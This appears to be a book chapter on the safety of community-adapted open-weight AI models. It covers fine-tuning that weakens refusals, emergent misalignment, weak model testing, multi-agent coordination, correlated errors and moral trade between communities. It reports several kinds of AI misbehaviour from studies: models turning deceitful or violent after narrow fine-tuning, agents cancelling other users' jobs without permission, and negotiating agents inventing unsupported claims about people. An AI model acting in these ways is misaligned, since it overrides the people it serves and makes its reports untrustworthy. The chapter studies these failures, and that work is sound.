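A church that adapts an open-weight model takes over the developer's job of making sure the model is safe. The developer may have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help with a weapon, and tested whether it did. Once the church has changed the model, those test results may no longer apply. This is a problem whatever the church believes, and it is the best-documented danger of having many separate AIs.

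### What fine-tuning does to safeguards

Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training examples are harmless. *SafeTune* (2026) trained a small Llama model on 8,000 doctor-patient conversations. The model answered medical exam questions about as well as before, but it refused only 57.5% of harmful requests, down from 87%. *HyperSafe* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised the average share of harmful answers from 1–5% to 19–31%. A church that trained a model to give warmer advice about marriage could weaken it in the same way, and testing it only on questions about marriage wouldn't reveal the problem.

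Training a model on opinions about one subject can also change its opinions on others, sometimes to extreme ones. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 right-leaning answers about economics and another on left-leaning answers to the same questions. The answers were dry and academic, but each copy's opinions also shifted in the same political direction on criminal justice, the environment and other subjects. When the researchers asked the models openly what they thought of various groups of people, the original GPT-4.1 never gave an extreme answer, but the right-leaning copy did so 28% of the time.

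The model seems to infer what kind of person would write such answers and imitate that person on everything else. Something similar may have happened when xAI told Grok to be politically incorrect in July 2025. A church that trains a model on its teaching about marriage could therefore end up with a chatbot that expresses views on race that nobody in the church holds. The model's views on other subjects moved much less when the researchers put a few of the same economics answers in the system prompt instead of training on them. Adding an equal amount of ordinary training data removed about half of the left-leaning copy's shift and most of the right-leaning copy's.

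Other researchers found smaller losses of safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four fairly small models on everyday tasks such as school mathematics. Harmful answers usually increased early in training and then declined, and the two larger models finished about as safe as they had started. Some apparent failures were measurement errors. A model trained on multiple-choice questions answered dangerous requests with a single letter, which an AI judge often marked as unsafe.

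The effect on safety also depends on the starting model. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) made 235 versions of four models using harmless conversations. Llama's safety stayed fairly stable, Qwen became slightly safer, and Gemma's safety fell the most. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested medical models that developers had already published and found that one family was safer than its starting model, while several others were less safe than theirs.

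In the most alarming kind of failure, a model trained on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, becomes deceitful or violent on unrelated subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for this in 12 open models and found it consistently in only two. In five of the seven training runs where it appeared, stopping earlier avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. However, the two models that consistently showed it were versions of DeepSeek and Qwen with more than 200 billion parameters, the sort an ambitious community would want.

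A competent team can therefore keep most of a model's safeguards and often repair the ones it damages, as long as someone notices the damage. The repair in *HyperSafe* brought harmful answers below 1%.

### Who tests the adapted model

Small developers leave little evidence that they have tested their models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. A third had no model card, the document that describes a model's uses and risks, and the cards tended to get shorter as people adapted one another's models. A model without a card may still have been tested, but a congregation that downloads it has no way to tell.

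The large developers of open models don't do much better. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviewed ten leading models and found that only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, came with tests of how well its safeguards survived deliberate tampering. *Position: Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card that anyone who changes a model must redo, because safety properties "do not automatically transfer" to the new version. The rule is sensible, but it would depend on volunteers and small companies following it.

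Poor testing by communities may add little danger of the worst kinds of misuse. If a Baptist church builds a chatbot from an open-weight model, someone who wants help with a weapon can already download the original model and gains nothing by using the church's version. The church's own members are more likely to be harmed. A depressed teenager, or a woman whose husband hits her, may confide in the chatbot because the church recommends it. Testing how it answers them doesn't require a laboratory, and a denomination could do it once for all its congregations.

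### When each group has its own agent

Separate AIs could also cause trouble by interfering with one another. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that act for different people who share something scarce. Its 77 scenarios included researchers sharing a computing budget too small for all their jobs, patients competing for appointments at a full clinic, programmers queuing to add their code before a deadline, and groups placing a joint food order or booking a trip. The study compared a team, in which each person had their own agent, with a coordinator, a single agent that served everybody.

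The coordinator usually did better. With Claude Opus 5, it achieved 64% of the best possible result on the computing budget, compared with 30% for a team whose agents could message one another. At the clinic the figures were 84% and 71%. In the group orders and bookings, one person always had a special request, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often.

Teams failed for several reasons. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did anything with the computing budget fell from 82% to 25%. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other agents' jobs without asking, while Opus 5 never did. On the group orders, agents sometimes completed the checkout before reading their messages.

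These results apply just as much to a world where everyone uses ChatGPT, so they aren't evidence against community AI in particular. They compare one agent with many. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, and their users had competing requests rather than rival values. If a million people each have a ChatGPT agent, those agents can get in one another's way too.

The coordinator's task was also easier than it would be between communities, because the researchers could rank the computing jobs by importance. The coordinator mostly inferred that ranking from what users said about deadlines and consequences. A Catholic school and a secular school that share a building have no agreed way to rank Mass against a biology club. A coordinator could still allocate the rooms, but one side might reasonably object to the coordinator's priorities.

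Real differences in values would probably worsen the problems seen in these experiments. Paliskara and colleagues cite research by Anthropic in which agents with incompatible goals readily escalated into a turf war. But simple rules helped a good deal. Clinic agents with firmer instructions about booking urgent patients succeeded 95% of the time, better than the coordinator, and teams of every size used their computing budget better with a leader. Communities could agree on procedures like these even if they disagreed about religion.

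The danger of an outright fight between AIs depends on whether attacking is easier than defending. If the two are about equally hard, the other AIs can contain one hostile AI, as a society contains its criminals. If attacking is much easier, each additional powerful AI adds to the risk of disaster. Most community AIs would be poor at both attack and defense, because they would be adapted from models months behind the best. They might have to rely on a large company or a government for protection.

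### Whether one flaw would affect everyone

The best safety argument for many AIs is that they wouldn't all fail together. Suppose ten communities use AI, and any model has a 10% chance of a serious hidden flaw, such as a tendency to encourage people to stop taking their medication. The communities could share one model, build ten unrelated ones, or adapt the same base model in ten ways. In the last case, suppose the base model has an 8% chance of having the flaw. If it doesn't, each community has about a 2.2% chance of introducing the flaw during fine-tuning, so each community's overall risk is still 10%.

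| Arrangement | Chance that at least one community has the flaw | Chance that all ten have it |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 10% | 10% |
| Ten unrelated models | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Ten versions of one base model | 26% | 8% |

On average, one community in ten has the flaw under every arrangement, but the arrangements differ in how the failures cluster. Unrelated models are much better if society can repair the damage from one failure, because nine communities are unharmed and everyone can learn from the tenth. They are worse if a single failure could be catastrophic for everybody, because at least one failure is far more likely with ten unrelated models. People who disagree about whether many AIs are safer may be expecting different kinds of failure.

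Adapting one base model gives up nearly all the protection against a general failure, because the chance that all ten fail only drops from 10% to 8%. The 8% is an assumption, but many adapted models share a starting point. Lambert and Brand (2026) found in *The ATOM Report* that Alibaba's Qwen family was the base for 69% of the new fine-tuned models they tracked in February 2026. If communities chose as other developers do, there would be about a 48% chance (0.69 × 0.69) that two picked at random both used Qwen. But Qwen includes many models, so the two communities' systems wouldn't necessarily have the same flaws.

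Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, use a formula for how many independent forecasters a group of AIs is worth. If *N* agents make errors with a correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the answer is

*N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ).*

In one experiment, ten copies of a small Llama model bet on which of two answers was true. The correlation between copies was about 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to 10 ÷ 7.3, or about 1.4, independent forecasters. Adding copies hardly helps, because the figure can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.43. Across four model families the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. Giving copies of a single model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, raised the figure from about 1.6 to 2.05, which is mildly encouraging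 for communities that can only write prompts.

Buying models from rival companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes regardless of who built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

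These studies measured mistakes about facts and predictions, but communities mainly want to change a model's values. A Catholic AI and a secular one built on Qwen might give opposite advice about assisted death and still make the same mistake about a drug dose. Because communities choose different alignment targets, fine-tuning gives a society some protection against a mistaken target, but much less against a flaw in a shared base model.

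The same distinction applies to the worry about one developer's values being imposed on everyone. If a company wrote a bad principle into its model's constitution, every community that relied on the model would get the bad advice at once, and in the worst case this could lead to value lock-in. Communities with their own alignment targets could notice where the model's advice differed from those targets and object. But they would have to check for differences, since customised models tend to slip back towards the opinions they expressed before customisation.

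### Whose idea of safety

The case for separate AIs would be weaker if including many people's values made a shared model less safe, because developers would then have a reason to leave some people out. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness, then used the ratings to fine-tune seven models.

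The study's main result was that keeping raters' disagreements in the training data reduced toxicity more than removing them. People disagreed about 85% of the answers that more than one of them had rated. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.158 for majority votes and 0.039 for answers on which all raters agreed. The comparison with unanimous answers isn't entirely fair, because using only those answers throws away most of the data. But averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all, so developers don't have to choose between listening to minorities and making a model less toxic.

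Training models for both low toxicity and emotional awareness reduced toxicity less than training for low toxicity alone. Training on women's ratings made models less toxic than training on men's, and training on liberals' ratings made them more emotionally aware than training on conservatives'. Another AI model, GPT-4o mini, scored the results, so part of the political difference could reflect how it rates emotional awareness.

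"Safety" in this study means not being offensive or cold, so the study doesn't suggest that a vote should decide whether a model helps someone make a bomb. The researchers also pooled people's ratings to train single models, so their result supports a shared model trained on more people's ratings at least as much as it supports separate models.

### Limits that every AI could share

Many of these dangers would shrink if communities chose their own values but all their AIs kept to a few common limits. A Baptist AI and a socialist one can disagree about almost everything and still refuse to help with a bioweapon, break into a hospital's computers or pretend to be human to defraud someone. Communities might accept such limits because each can have its own reasons for them, as in Gabriel's overlapping consensus.

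The hard cases involve a community's power over its own members. The committee that runs Israel's kosher phones might call blocking crisis hotlines a local value, while a woman who needed one would call it a danger. A reasonable common limit would be that no community's AI may hide emergency help from its users or report them for seeking it. Some religious leaders would object, so somebody would need the authority to settle even a short list of common limits, and polycentric governance doesn't specify who.

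Several bodies could enforce common limits, and each has a weakness:

- *Developers* can write limits into their licences. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that licences with acceptable-use policies have been replacing more permissive ones. But Laufer and colleagues found that adapted models tend to carry looser licences than the originals, at times in conflict with the original terms.
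- *Companies that host models* can watch how customers use them and cut off the ones who break the rules. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that nobody can do this once people have downloaded the parameters. The independence that protects a church from a company's change of policy also protects a sect that has removed the safeguards.
- *App stores and cloud providers* can act quickly, as Parler discovered. But they would have to judge which communities had gone too far.
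- *Governments* can punish harmful conduct whichever AI someone used, and can inspect schools and hospitals. They would have more trouble with a small group that kept its model secret.

The base model is probably the most practical place to set limits, because few organisations make good ones. Community AIs' reliance on the same few base models makes them likely to fail together, but it also makes them easier to govern, since a safeguard that survived fine-tuning in those models would protect thousands of adapted ones. No such safeguard is reliable yet. Requiring one would also take international agreement, because the most popular base models are Chinese and American law doesn't control what Alibaba publishes in China.

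### Trading across moral differences

Outside the common limits, communities would still want incompatible things, and their AIs could bargain over them. Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) describes one way to do this. People can make a moral trade when they have different ideas of what would make the world better, much as they trade goods when they want different ones. Suppose one friend thinks eating meat is a grave wrong and another cares most about global poverty. The second agrees to stop eating meat if the first gives part of their income to charity. Each thinks the world has improved, although neither has changed the other's mind.

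Groups could do the same on a larger scale. If a church and a humanist association each planned to spend $50,000 on opposite sides of a local vote, and the two campaigns would roughly cancel out, both groups could give the money to a food bank instead. The vote would probably turn out the same, and the food bank would gain $100,000. An AI that knew a community's priorities well could look for hundreds of such deals, including ones too small for the leaders to bother with. This partly answers Yudkowsky's fear that people with different targets will fight over them, because a group that can get much of what it wants by trading has less reason to fight.

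Ord saw that these trades depend on trust. Each side must believe that the other will keep its promise and wouldn't have done the same thing without the trade. The humanists gain nothing if the church never intended to campaign. A group might even announce a campaign it didn't want so that it could get something in return for cancelling it, and an AI that bargained aggressively for its own side could be good at finding such threats. Contracts and shared records would help show whether each side had kept its promise, but not what it would have done without the trade.

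Some groups will also refuse to trade over the things they care about most. A pastor who believes abortion is murder may refuse to stop opposing it in return for any amount of help for the poor. Trade is more promising for money, school timetables and the use of shared buildings, where a community can give something up without feeling that it has taken part in something wrong.

Today's AI agents would be risky negotiators between communities. In the group orders and bookings that Paliskara and colleagues studied, Claude agents made at least one unsupported claim about a person in more than half of the episodes. If a church's agent invented a promise from its congregation, a humanist group would have good reason not to deal with that agent again.
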